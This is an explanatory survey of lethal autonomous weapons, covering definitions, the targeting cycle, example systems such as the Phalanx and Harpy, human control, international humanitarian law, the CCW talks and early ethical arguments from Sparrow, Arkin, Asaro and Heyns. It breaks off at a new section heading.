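# Lethal autonomous weapons: how they are defined, the debate over human control, and the ethical case made by religious leaders

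## What an autonomous weapon does, and the law that applies to it

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without a human operator carrying out those steps. The United Nations uses this term, while campaigners usually say "killer robots". Philosophers began to write about such weapons in 2007. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under a treaty on conventional weapons, and since 2017 through a Group of Governmental Experts. Churches joined the debate in the 2010s. Pope Francis called for a ban when he addressed G7 leaders in June 2024, and Pope Leo XIV took up the subject in an encyclical, a teaching letter to the whole Church, in May 2026.

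The Geneva group's working draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a weapon as an integrated combination of one or more weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts even if a person has set the kind of target in advance or its users send it only against objects. The description does not mention artificial intelligence, and some fairly old weapons with simple software fit it. States are still arguing over the wording. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that some writers even class landmines as autonomous weapons.

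### The steps of an attack

Armed forces plan and carry out attacks in a cycle. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published military doctrines into four phases: setting the goals, identifying targets and choosing the means to attack them, executing the mission, and judging the result. In practice the phases overlap, and later ones can lead back to earlier ones. Armed forces use force in the third phase, but they may have made the decision to use it in the first or second.

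The attack itself breaks down into smaller steps:

- **Detect.** A radar, camera or radio receiver picks something up.
- **Identify.** A person or a computer compares it with a description of the target, such as an incoming missile, a type of tank or a particular man.
- **Select.** Out of the things that fit the description, one becomes the object of this attack.
- **Engage.** The weapon fires, or flies into the target.
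- **Assess.** Someone or something checks whether the attack worked and whether to repeat it.

Machines can take over any of these steps, and they have done the first since radar was invented. A guided missile performs part of the fourth when it steers itself towards an aircraft that a pilot has chosen. Most definitions of autonomy focus on selecting and engaging targets, which diplomats call the critical functions.

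A small attack drone may become autonomous through a series of minor changes. With a live video link, the pilot finds, recognises and chooses the target, and the drone only flies. Image-recognition software can then take over part of the identification by marking likely vehicles on the pilot's screen. Another function lets the drone keep pursuing a chosen vehicle if the link fails. If the drone no longer has to wait for the pilot's choice, it performs the whole sequence itself, and this last change may require only different permissions in the software.

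People still decide what to attack, but they do so earlier and in more general terms. Blanchard and Bruun explain that an autonomous weapon carries out a decision people have already made about a type of target, applying it to a particular object during the attack. For example, a commander decides that enemy air-defence radars in a certain valley should be destroyed, and the weapon determines which radar to strike and when.

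### Three systems

Three kinds of system divide the steps in different ways.

| Step | Ship's close-in gun, in automatic mode | Loitering munition that hunts radars | Software that lists human targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The gun's own sensors | The munition's radio receiver | Intelligence data, such as phone locations |
| Identify | The gun's computer | The munition's computer, from a stored library of signals | The software, from patterns in the data |
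| Select | The gun's computer | The munition's computer | The software proposes, an officer approves |
| Engage | The gun | The munition | A separate weapon and its crew |
| Assess | The gun's computer | People, by other means | People, sometimes with software |

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre Gatling gun that American warships carry as a last defence against missiles and aircraft. It first went to sea in 1980. According to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), it can autonomously search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage a target, then assess whether it has been destroyed. The current version can also fire at helicopters, drones and small fast boats, so its targets may have people in them.

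Engineers decided years in advance what the gun's computer treats as a threat, and the ship's command authorises the gun's use. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) describes how an operator normally controls the gun directly and switches on the automatic mode when more threats approach than a person can follow. The gun then selects its own targets, and the operator can only switch it off. The operator has little time to do so, because a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers three kilometres in ten seconds, and the gun, at its highest rate of fire, empties its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds.

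A loitering munition is a cross between a drone and a missile. It circles over an area until it finds something to attack, then destroys itself in the attack. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition that searches for air-defence radars. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" in the brochure *HARPY* (2025). IAI's website advertises that a crew can launch it without knowing beforehand where the target is.

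Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, a trade-press account from the mid-2000s, describes a Harpy mission. Staff at a ground control centre plan the flight, set the waypoints that define the patrol area and program each munition. A rocket launches each munition from a canister on a truck, and one battery can launch 54 at once. The munition flies to its patrol area and can stay there for several hours, searching for radar signals. When it detects one, its computer compares the signal with a library of hostile emitters and ranks the threat. If the signal matches, the munition goes into a near-vertical dive and explodes just above the antenna. If the radar goes silent first, the munition can break off and resume circling. If it finds no radar at all, it destroys itself over a designated place.

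With this munition, people make all their decisions before launch. Planners choose the area, the duration and the signals in its library. The munition then determines whether to attack, which radar to hit and when. Its seeker responds to radio emissions, so it cannot detect a bus that has stopped beside the radar. It breaks off the attack only if it loses the signal, even if people are standing nearby.

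The third example is a decision-support system, software that proposes or ranks targets while a person formally decides whether to attack. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) separates systems that process intelligence, for instance by sorting material for analysts, from those that nominate targets. A nominating program may compare a person's habits and movements with those of suspected fighters and add the person to a list if they match. Blanchard and Bruun cite reports that the Israeli system Habsora, used in Gaza, recommends targets in rapid succession while a human operator keeps formal authority over each strike.

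Decisions in this case are spread over more people and more time. Developers choose the data and the patterns that count as suspicious. Someone decides how strong a match has to be before a name goes on the list. An officer approves or rejects the name, perhaps hours or days before a strike, and an aircrew or an artillery unit carries out the attack. Because a person, at least formally, selects the target, the software is not an autonomous weapon under the Geneva draft, though it can still determine whom the officer considers.

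### In, on and out of the loop

People often classify these arrangements by a person's position relative to "the loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each attack, as the officer with the target list does. With a human *on the loop*, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as the Phalanx operator can once the automatic mode is on. With a human *out of the loop*, no person can intervene after activation, as with the Harpy, a fire-and-forget weapon.

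One machine can carry all three labels, which is partly why they do not form a scale from much control to none. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes the lawyer Brian Cox on a system that runs with a human in, on or out of the loop "depending on the preference of the operator". The American company Anduril marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. An inspector could not tell from such a drone's hardware which label applied on a given day.

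The same attack can be described as having a human in the loop or not, depending on which part of the attack "the loop" refers to. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and fires. The missile flies to where the aircraft is expected to be, turns on its own radar, detects the aircraft and calculates how to hit it. A human is in the loop for the decision to launch but not for the final approach.

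Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the American policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, similarly distinguishes a tactical loop, around the individual weapon, from an operational loop, around the commander who approves the mission. He would drop the loop labels and speak of human judgement before a weapon's release. He also wants American forces to field these weapons sooner, and his wording makes that easier because a commander could satisfy it by giving authorisation well before the weapon finds a target. Still, he seems right about the labels, since "loop" suggests continuous supervision, and nobody supervises an ordinary guided missile all the way to impact.

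The labels also leave out what the person knows and how long he or she has to decide. Manufacturers of loitering munitions mostly say that theirs have a human in the loop. *Loitering munitions* (2023), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that they typically mean an operator watches over a two-way datalink and must authorise the release of force. How much control this gives the operator depends on what the screen shows and whether the link survives jamming. An officer who has an hour to review sixty names is in the loop despite having only one minute for each, while a planner who has studied a valley for two days before sending a Harpy into it is out of the loop.

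Blanchard and Bruun see a particular danger in automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In the worst case, they write, the officer only nominally oversees a decision-support system, and forces are in effect using it as an autonomous weapon.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to all three systems. It binds states and people, and the Geneva draft says expressly that it does not bind machines. So for each rule, one has to ask which person applies it and when.

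The main text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. It had 175 ratifications by June 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. The rules below bind those states too, because they are also customary law, which comes from the settled practice of states.

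Under the principle of distinction, parties to a conflict must tell civilians and civilian objects apart from combatants and military objectives, and may direct attacks only at the latter. The lawyer Queguiner calls this the basic rule and traces it to Article 48 of the protocol. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. A radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles is a lawful target, but the approach radar of a civilian airport normally is not. The people who fill a Harpy's signal library have to make that distinction before the munition is launched.

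**Proportionality.** An attack on a lawful target can still be illegal. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, state the rule as a ban on attacks whose expected incidental harm to civilians "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". For example, an enemy radar parked in a schoolyard is a military objective, but attacking it would be unlawful if silencing it would make little difference to the battle and the explosion would probably kill thirty children. The rule doesn't specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify. Diakonia's *The principle of proportionality* describes it as one of the hardest rules in this body of law to apply, because civilian harm and military advantage are so different.

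Those who plan and carry out attacks must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. For example, an officer who receives an address from a target list can check recent surveillance of the building, choose a smaller bomb, or wait until the family upstairs has left. The duty is continuous. A speaker at a roundtable in Sanremo said that it usually lasts until the attack and sometimes continues during it, and that it falls on those with both the authority and the practical ability to take precautions (International Institute of Humanitarian Law [IIHL], 2021).

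That last condition matters a great deal for the Harpy. Once it is on its way, no one can practically call off the dive, so the precautions have to be built into the plan by limiting the area, the length of the patrol and the library of signals. Blanchard and Bruun identify timing as the central legal worry about autonomous weapons. Users judge distinction and proportionality before they activate the system, and that judgement may be out of date by the time the weapon strikes. Refugees, for example, may have entered a valley that was empty at activation. The military advantage can also change, since a radar that covers a bridge is a less valuable target after the bridge has fallen. The Phalanx is less exposed to this problem because it fires within seconds or minutes of the operator's decision, and because the open sea holds fewer civilians than a town, though civilian ships would raise the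 risk in a busy strait.

Target-list software raises a different problem from autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks the civilian unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake on a list causes harm only if a person believes the list and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun therefore ask how far an officer may rely on a statistical estimate when the law requires a judgement about a specific person at a specific place and time. They report broad agreement that the law lets people rely on automated tools within limits, and that people must still be able to foresee and control, within reason, what a weapon will do. States have not settled where those limits lie.

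### The Martens clause and the review of new weapons

Because treaties rarely keep up with weapons, the law contains a fallback, the Martens clause, named after a Russian delegate at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, Friedrich Martens. A modern version appears in Article 1 of Additional Protocol I, in the text published by the ICRC. It provides that where no treaty covers a case, civilians and soldiers are still protected by legal principles derived from long-standing custom, humanity and "the dictates of public conscience".

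No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the clause comes up constantly in the debate, and the Geneva draft repeats it almost word for word. Lawyers who read it cautiously think it only means that customary law still applies where no treaty does. Others read it more boldly and treat humanity and public conscience as standards in their own right, which a weapon could fail to meet even if it broke no other rule.

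Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For a Harpy, reviewers would want to know how often the seeker confuses civilian and military signals, and over what terrain and for how long a commander could lawfully send it out. The United States is not a party to the protocol but also reviews its weapons. Horowitz notes that under the Pentagon's directive, an autonomous weapon would fail its legal review if forces could not use it in compliance with the law of armed conflict.

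These reviews are limited because each state examines its own weapons and no international body checks the result. The Geneva draft only encourages states to exchange their practices voluntarily. It is also unclear how far the duty to review extends beyond weapons. Article 36 plainly covers autonomous weapons but may not cover target-list software, even though such software can shape thousands of attacks. Blanchard and Bruun report the ICRC's position that states should review this software when it is part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons. They add that neither states nor experts have yet addressed the question systematically.

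### The CCW and its consensus rule

The Geneva talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which opened for signature in 1981 and entered into force in 1983. The convention provides a general framework, and separate protocols deal with particular weapons. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explain that the convention applies two general rules, one against indiscriminate attacks and one against weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Its five protocols cover weapons that injure with fragments invisible to x-rays; mines and booby traps; incendiary weapons; blinding lasers; and explosive remnants of war. Many participants in the talks have hoped for a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons.

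Because the CCW deals with armed conflict, the expert group has kept mainly to humanitarian law. But at the UN General Assembly, states have raised human rights, the spread of the technology and the risk of accidental escalation.

CCW states take decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a text by objecting. The rule also governs the expert group, whose mandate for 2024 and 2025 was to formulate elements of an instrument "by consensus", as quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. It applies again when the parties decide whether to open treaty negotiations and whether to adopt the result. Agreement on single paragraphs does not bind anyone, because the draft opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

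Each protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a state that dislikes one could decline to join. The veto also lets that state block the protocol under the CCW for everyone else. Supporters of regulation benefit from the veto too, because any protocol that passes has the assent of the military powers that would have to change their behaviour. So far the rule has mostly produced delay. The expert group's 2020 round ended in April 2021 without an agreed substantive report. Later in 2021 the group could not agree on how to reflect its own discussions, so the chair attached a personal summary to the report.

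## The first ethical arguments, from 2007, and the replies to them

In *Killer Robots*, published seven years before the first Geneva meeting, Sparrow (2007) asked who should stand trial if an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. At the time, the US Army was planning what the press called a robot army. Over the next eight years, other writers added arguments from the law of war, human dignity and the nature of moral judgement, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin set out the opposing case.

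### Sparrow and the responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, thought that fire-and-forget munitions like the Harpy raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. He was writing about a future machine that learns from experience and acts on reasons of its own, so that nobody can fully predict it. In his example, an aircraft controlled by such a machine bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and shown that they want to surrender. The machine has identified them correctly, but it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that the bombing would frighten other enemy troops.

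His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. When a sufficiently autonomous machine kills, neither the programmer, nor the commander, nor the machine can fairly bear that responsibility.
3. It is therefore wrong to send such machines to war.

The first premise rests on respect for the enemy. Sparrow writes that an army which kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that the families of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The premise also has a practical basis, because courts cannot prosecute war crimes without identifying a culprit. Sparrow accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, but he objects to a weapon that by its nature typically leaves nobody to blame.

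For the second premise he examines each candidate.

Programmers are at fault if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong target, the buyer takes on the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares holding programmers responsible for those choices to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving their care.

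Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible because they already do so with artillery. An officer who orders a barrage accepts that some shells will land off target, and answers for the deaths. Sparrow thinks the comparison fails once a machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence but do not determine what it does. Punishing the officer would mean punishing someone for decisions they did not control.

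He argues that a machine cannot be blamed unless it can suffer, because blame makes sense only where punishment does, and punishment requires an offender who can suffer. Destroying a computer might satisfy a desire for revenge, but it would not punish anything. If engineers built a machine whose suffering moved people as a human being's does, it would be a moral person. Sending it to war in place of soldiers would then defeat the purpose of replacing them, because its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death.

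Child soldiers are in a similar position. They make real decisions, so their commanders do not fully control them, yet they are too young to be blamed. Sparrow expected autonomous weapons to be in this intermediate position for the foreseeable future. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004.

The usual reply is that commanders answer for the weapons they choose to release. Reason's *Killer Robots*, a magazine article, attributes this reply to two legal scholars, Hollis and Margulies. Hollis points out that states and their representatives are already supposed to answer for war crimes by the forces they command, and could do the same for robots. The South African lawyer Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' independent expert on unlawful killings, was less sure. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary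 executions* (2013) notes that commanders are normally liable for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known of the plan and failed to prevent it, or failed to punish it afterwards. A commander who does not understand the software may fall outside that rule. Heyns also listed possible remedies. States could assign responsibility before anyone uses the weapon, record and review every lethal use, divide responsibility among several people, or rely more on the responsibility of the state itself.

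These remedies deal with much of the problem. Sparrow excused the officer because blaming him would be unfair, but an officer who has accepted responsibility beforehand can hardly complain of unfairness. An officer who chooses to release a weapon he cannot predict will also often be culpable, because he has a duty to take precautions. The remaining case is the careful officer whose well-tested machine does something nobody could have foreseen. If this happens rarely, it resembles the accidents that Sparrow tolerates, and a careful officer would stop using a machine that did it often. The gap in responsibility therefore seems narrower than Sparrow supposed. Still, an officer's prior agreement to take responsibility might satisfy a court without giving a bereaved family the reasons that Sparrow thought they deserved.

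Other critics deny that there is a middle region, where a machine decides for itself but cannot take the blame, or deny that it matters. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, published in the same journal as Sparrow's article, argues that his case rests on an incoherent assumption and concludes that these weapons are not wrong in principle. The objection can be put as a dilemma: either the machine merely carries out decisions that people built into it, and they are responsible, or it decides for itself and can take the blame. Sparrow's example of child soldiers is a fair answer, since they plainly make decisions but cannot take the blame. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, argues against Sparrow that there could be reasons to punish a machine.

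### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* that machines could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. According to Schieman in the journal *Existenz*, Arkin reasoned that because soldiers frequently break the law, a robot only has to improve on them. His main evidence was a US Army survey of the mental health of soldiers who had served in Iraq. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, which sides with Arkin, calls the survey's results staggering and says that soldiers admitted to war crimes, had seen others that nobody reported, and often did not know what counts as one.

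Arkin expected machines to do better partly because they feel no anger, fear or frustration. They could also carry better sensors, process information faster and avoid the biases that distort human judgement under pressure. Engineers could make them more cautious about harming civilians, because a machine does not have to protect its own life. Heyns, who took this side of the argument seriously, gives the example of a soldier who meets a stranger and cannot tell whether he is a fighter. The soldier may shoot at once out of an instinct to survive, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first. He adds that robots do not commit rape and can keep a digital record of what they did.

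To hold the machine to the law, Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", by analogy with the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, describes how engineers would translate the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's orders into programmed constraints, and how the governor would block any action that broke one. It would sit between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out. In outline, Arkin's design makes these checks:

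1. The sensors and recognition software report what the target appears to be, where it is and how certain the identification is.
2. The governor looks for a prohibition. If the target is a hospital or a soldier who has surrendered, the attack stops.
3. It looks for an order or a rule of engagement that positively requires the attack. Without one the weapon holds its fire, even if nothing forbids shooting.
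4. It compares the available weapons and firing positions by the harm they would probably do to civilians, and chooses the least harmful one that will still destroy the target. If the harm would be excessive in every case, the weapon does not fire.

Suppose a drone finds a truck with a machine gun parked outside a clinic. The truck is a lawful target and the drone's orders cover it, so the attack passes the second and third checks. At the fourth, the governor rejects a large bomb because the blast would reach the wards. It then checks whether a smaller missile fired from another direction would also hit the clinic. If it would, the drone waits for the truck to leave. Even a much simpler machine could follow a rule never to fire on marked hospitals. Dakota Digital Academy discusses the 2015 American air attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in connection with such a rule.

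Heyns observes that if such a machine existed, states might even have a duty to use it, just as some human rights groups have said that armies with precise bombs should use them. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, adds that the soldiers whom machines would replace would face less risk of death, of psychological injury and of doing wrong. It argues that any argument for a ban has to outweigh these benefits.

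Asaro answers part of this well. Remotely controlled weapons already take soldiers out of danger, which removes much of the fear that leads to mistakes. A program that judges better than people do could also advise them and leave the decision to them. His answer works less well when the enemy jams the radio link or the fighting moves faster than a person can follow. Sparrow had predicted in 2007 that these pressures would lead armies to drop human approval.

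A more serious weakness in Arkin's case is that the survey is evidence of how badly soldiers behave, but not of how well a robot would. The governor also depends entirely on its first step, identifying what the camera shows. If it mistakes a farmer's hoe for a rifle, all the later checks will rely on that error, even if their rules are right.

### Whether a machine could obey the law of war

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) challenged this part of Arkin's proposal. It argued that the law of war often requires human judgement, especially an understanding of what other people intend, as when a soldier has to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter. It concluded that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with the law, even with safeguards like the governor, because robots lack this understanding.

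Asaro shows how much judgement the law can demand. According to guidance from the Red Cross, civilians lose their protection only while their actions meet three conditions. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations, or to kill or injure people or damage things that the law protects. It must cause that harm directly, in one step. And the person must intend it to help one side in the conflict against the other. A man who shoots at soldiers to stop them from unlawfully killing his family does not meet the last condition, though he may look exactly like an insurgent on camera.

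*Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2018) cites similar cases from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, such as insurgents burying their dead and children forced to carry rifles. He also distinguished the easy proportionality problem of choosing the munition that will kill the fewest children near a school, which software might do, from the hard problem of deciding whether any military advantage justifies an attack there. Arkin's fourth check solves the easy problem, but it needs the target's value as an input. That value changes during the battle, so a commander would have to keep supplying it.

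In a 2013 reply to Human Rights Watch, Michael Schmitt, an American expert on the law of war, argued that the organisation had confused weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of weapons. A weapon is indiscriminate in itself only if nobody could ever direct it at a lawful target. A machine that cannot recognise civilians could still be lawful in a desert or on the high seas, where there may be none. An officer who sent the same machine into a crowded town would be using a lawful weapon unlawfully. Heyns reached a similar view, although he wanted states to suspend development. He thought a system that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law, while one that has to distinguish a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not.

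Schmitt seems right that the rules of distinction and proportionality do not by themselves forbid every autonomous weapon. But Human Rights Watch's practical point still holds in towns and in wars against insurgents, where fighters do not wear uniforms and soldiers have to interpret what people are doing. Together, the two positions support limits on where and against whom armies may use these weapons.

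Human Rights Watch and Schmitt also disagreed about the Martens clause. Human Rights Watch thought fully autonomous weapons would probably violate it because they offend the public conscience. Schmitt read the clause cautiously and considered the existing rules on attacks sufficient. Even the Human Rights Watch reading requires evidence of what offends the public conscience. Asaro reported strong misgivings among officers, engineers and ordinary people, but only from his own conversations with them. Without better evidence of public opinion, the clause added little to the other arguments in 2012.

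### Contingent and in-principle objections

Engineers could eventually overcome many of the difficulties that Human Rights Watch described. Asaro therefore separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions acceptably well from the moral question of whether it should make them at all. Philosophers call an objection contingent if it depends on the flaws of particular machines, and in-principle if it would apply even to a perfect machine.

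Misidentified targets, malfunctions, hacking and a poor grasp of context are problems that better technology could solve. Arguments from dignity and from moral reasons are meant to hold however good the technology becomes. The responsibility gap doesn't fit neatly into either group, because technical progress makes it worse. Commanders are responsible for what a simple machine does, but when a machine acts more independently, no one can properly be held responsible unless the machine has become a moral person.

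Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield who supports a ban, finds the argument based on the machines' limits the most convincing. In 2018 she saw no good reason to expect that engineers could program or train a machine to understand what is morally acceptable. If well founded, that forecast would be enough for governments to act on, because they have to decide about weapons they could build soon. But AI has improved a great deal since 2018, and supporters of a ban based only on what machines cannot do will have to defend it again each time machines learn to do more.

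### Dignity

Peter Asaro, an American philosopher of technology, argues that killing in war is lawful only if it is not arbitrary. To ensure that it is not, a person must consider the life at stake and judge that the circumstances justify taking it. A machine can sort people into categories, but it cannot consider a life in this sense, so Asaro concludes that nobody may hand the decision over to it.

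Asaro supports this with a comparison to a court. Defendants have a right to question the rules and how a judge applies them, and to appeal to human understanding. Even a computer that gave more accurate verdicts would deny them that right. Officers may delegate the authority to kill, but only to someone who can also take responsibility for using it. Asaro also writes that a poorly trained person who has to approve a rapid stream of targets on a screen may be no better than an automaton. This objection would apply to many uses of the target-list software described earlier.

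Heyns made a similar case to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013. He wrote that even if machines could obey the law and would save lives on average, it might be inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill, including enemy fighters, and that if it is wrong, no level of technical performance can make up for it. He wanted a human being to make each decision and feel the gravity of each death. "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter", he told the Council, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. He also pointed out that although soldiers can behave far worse than the law allows, they can also behave better than it requires and sometimes show mercy, whereas a machine built to meet the legal minimum would never do more. In later work he added that the machine's victims have no chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity. Religious leaders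 would later put dignity at the centre of their case.

The obvious reply is that a shell cannot grasp the value of a life either. Artillery kills people whom the gunners never see, and a soldier under bombardment cannot appeal to anyone's humanity. Sparrow had moved on from responsibility in *Robots and respect* (2016), arguing that autonomous targeting fails to respect the humanity of enemies, although he conceded that the case for such targeting was stronger than its critics admit. Jenkins and Purves (2016) replied, in a paper also titled *Robots and Respect*, that the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. *Robots as "Evil Means"* (2016), Sparrow's response, defends the idea that some means of war are evil in themselves. Heyns could point to landmines, which he believed states had banned partly because a device should not have the power of life and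 death, but no one has banned artillery.

An officer who orders a barrage chooses a place and a time, while one who releases an autonomous weapon chooses a type of target and leaves the machine to find the individual targets. This creates a difficulty for Asaro's principle. If it requires careful thought before each use of force, the planner who studied a valley for two days before launching a Harpy has arguably met it. If it requires thought about each person who dies, it also forbids most artillery fire. The argument is more persuasive against weapons that pick out individual people than against those that hunt radars, because a person can be misjudged in ways that a radar cannot.

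Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, try to avoid the problem with artillery. They suggest that soldiers on both sides implicitly accept that other human beings may target them, and that machines are not part of this "martial contract". Artillery does not break the contract because a human being fires the shell. It is hard, however, to show that soldiers ever agreed to such precise terms. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh uses Asaro's appeal to law to reach the opposite conclusion. He argues that people bring their biases to every decision, while engineers could build robots that enforce the law without bias, and that respect for the rule of law would then require armies to use them.

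Sharkey agrees that autonomous weapons offend against dignity but advises campaigners not to rely on that argument, because the word has too many meanings. It can mean a worth that every human being has and nobody can take away, or a standing that humiliation destroys. A prisoner in a concentration camp therefore keeps dignity in the first sense but loses it in the second. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whom she discusses, treats dignity as a short list of basic rights that belong to individuals. He thinks autonomous weapons threaten civilians' dignity mainly by making them live in dread, which remotely controlled drones can also do.

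Sharkey illustrates the vagueness with a South Korean university, KAIST, whose president promised in 2018 that it would do no research "counter to human dignity". It was not clear which projects this ruled out besides autonomous weapons, or whether it covered all military work. A treaty would have the same problem. She recommends combining the argument from dignity with arguments based on the law of war and international stability.

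### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for an objection that would hold against any future machine without also condemning driverless cars. They offered two. A blog post, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), sets out the first:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can write moral judgement down as a complete set of principles.
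2. Nobody can do that.
3. Therefore machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

The three philosophers drew on John McDowell for the second premise. He held that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. If so, Arkin's governor would sometimes permit attacks that a good soldier would refuse. Philosophical Disquisitions objected to the first premise on the grounds that a machine can learn from a large collection of examples without anyone stating the principles behind them. The Gradient makes the related criticism that the argument relies on an outdated picture of AI. Engineers now build the most capable systems by training them on examples, so the first premise no longer describes how those systems work.

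The same blog post also discusses whether moral judgement matters if the machine gets better results. In its example, a conscientious soldier picks a morally wrong target 20 per cent of the time because he is slow and often misreads the scene. A machine with no moral understanding does so 5 per cent of the time, so it seems perverse to prefer the soldier.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accepted that machines might make fewer mistakes of fact and timing, so their second objection does not depend on mistakes. They argued that the ethics of war requires those who kill to act for the right reasons. A machine cannot do this, even when it chooses the right target, because it cannot take anything to count for or against an action. They compared it to a soldier who joins the army out of racial hatred but obeys every rule. Most people would object to an army that sent him to kill the people he hates,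 even if he killed them lawfully.

Unlike the machine, the racist has a bad motive, which weakens the comparison. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) uses this difference. Real soldiers do not always have good motives, so it may be better to send a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason than troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for a right one. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, concludes that the argument is unsound. The three philosophers' other example, a sociopath who feels no moral concern, is closer to the machine. But some of the unease about sending him to war surely comes from doubt that he would keep obeying the rules, and a well-tested machine might not raise that doubt.

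Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also stopped short of claiming grounds for an absolute ban. They described a reason that always counts against autonomous weapons but can be outweighed, for instance if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. On their account, then, an army could justify using the machine in the example above, and the moral question again depends on evidence about how well the machine performs.

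### A lower threshold for war

The last of the early arguments is that autonomous weapons may make governments more willing to go to war. Heyns reasons that people's reluctance to die, to lose those they love and to kill restrains governments. Autonomous weapons weaken all three restraints for the side that has them, and its citizens may lose interest and leave the matter to officials. Supporters compare using the weapons with sending soldiers, but Heyns points out that where the public would not support an invasion, the alternative may be not to fight. More frequent wars could therefore raise the total number of deaths even if each war killed fewer people.

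Heyns considers the objection that, by the same logic, states should not develop precise bombs or anything else that makes war less bloody. He answers that reducing the danger to soldiers is different from removing it, because a conflict in which one side risks only money is closer to one-sided killing than to war. That does not quite settle the matter, since drone pilots on another continent are already out of danger. Autonomy adds reach and numbers, because the weapons can operate where no radio link exists and do not each need a pilot. Heyns also warns that an enemy who finds no soldiers to attack may attack the other side's civilians instead.

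Wars could also start or grow without anyone deciding on them. Asaro recalls the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs drove the Dow Jones index down by about 1,000 points, or 9 per cent. He suggests that opposing autonomous weapons could escalate a clash in a similar way. Sharkey cites the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini's fear that swarms of autonomous weapons could destroy a country's nuclear forces before it could retaliate, which would make striking first more attractive.

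When these predictions were made, there had been no wars between such forces to test them on. Two well-armed states might be as cautious with autonomous weapons as with any others. But better machines would not remove the worry about lowering the threshold for war. If Arkin succeeded, that worry would grow, because a weapon that spared civilians as well as soldiers would further reduce the political risk of going to war. The Geneva talks are poorly placed to address this, because the law of war regulates how armies fight, and other rules cover the decision to go to war.

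## Competing definitions and the idea of human control, 2012 to 2021

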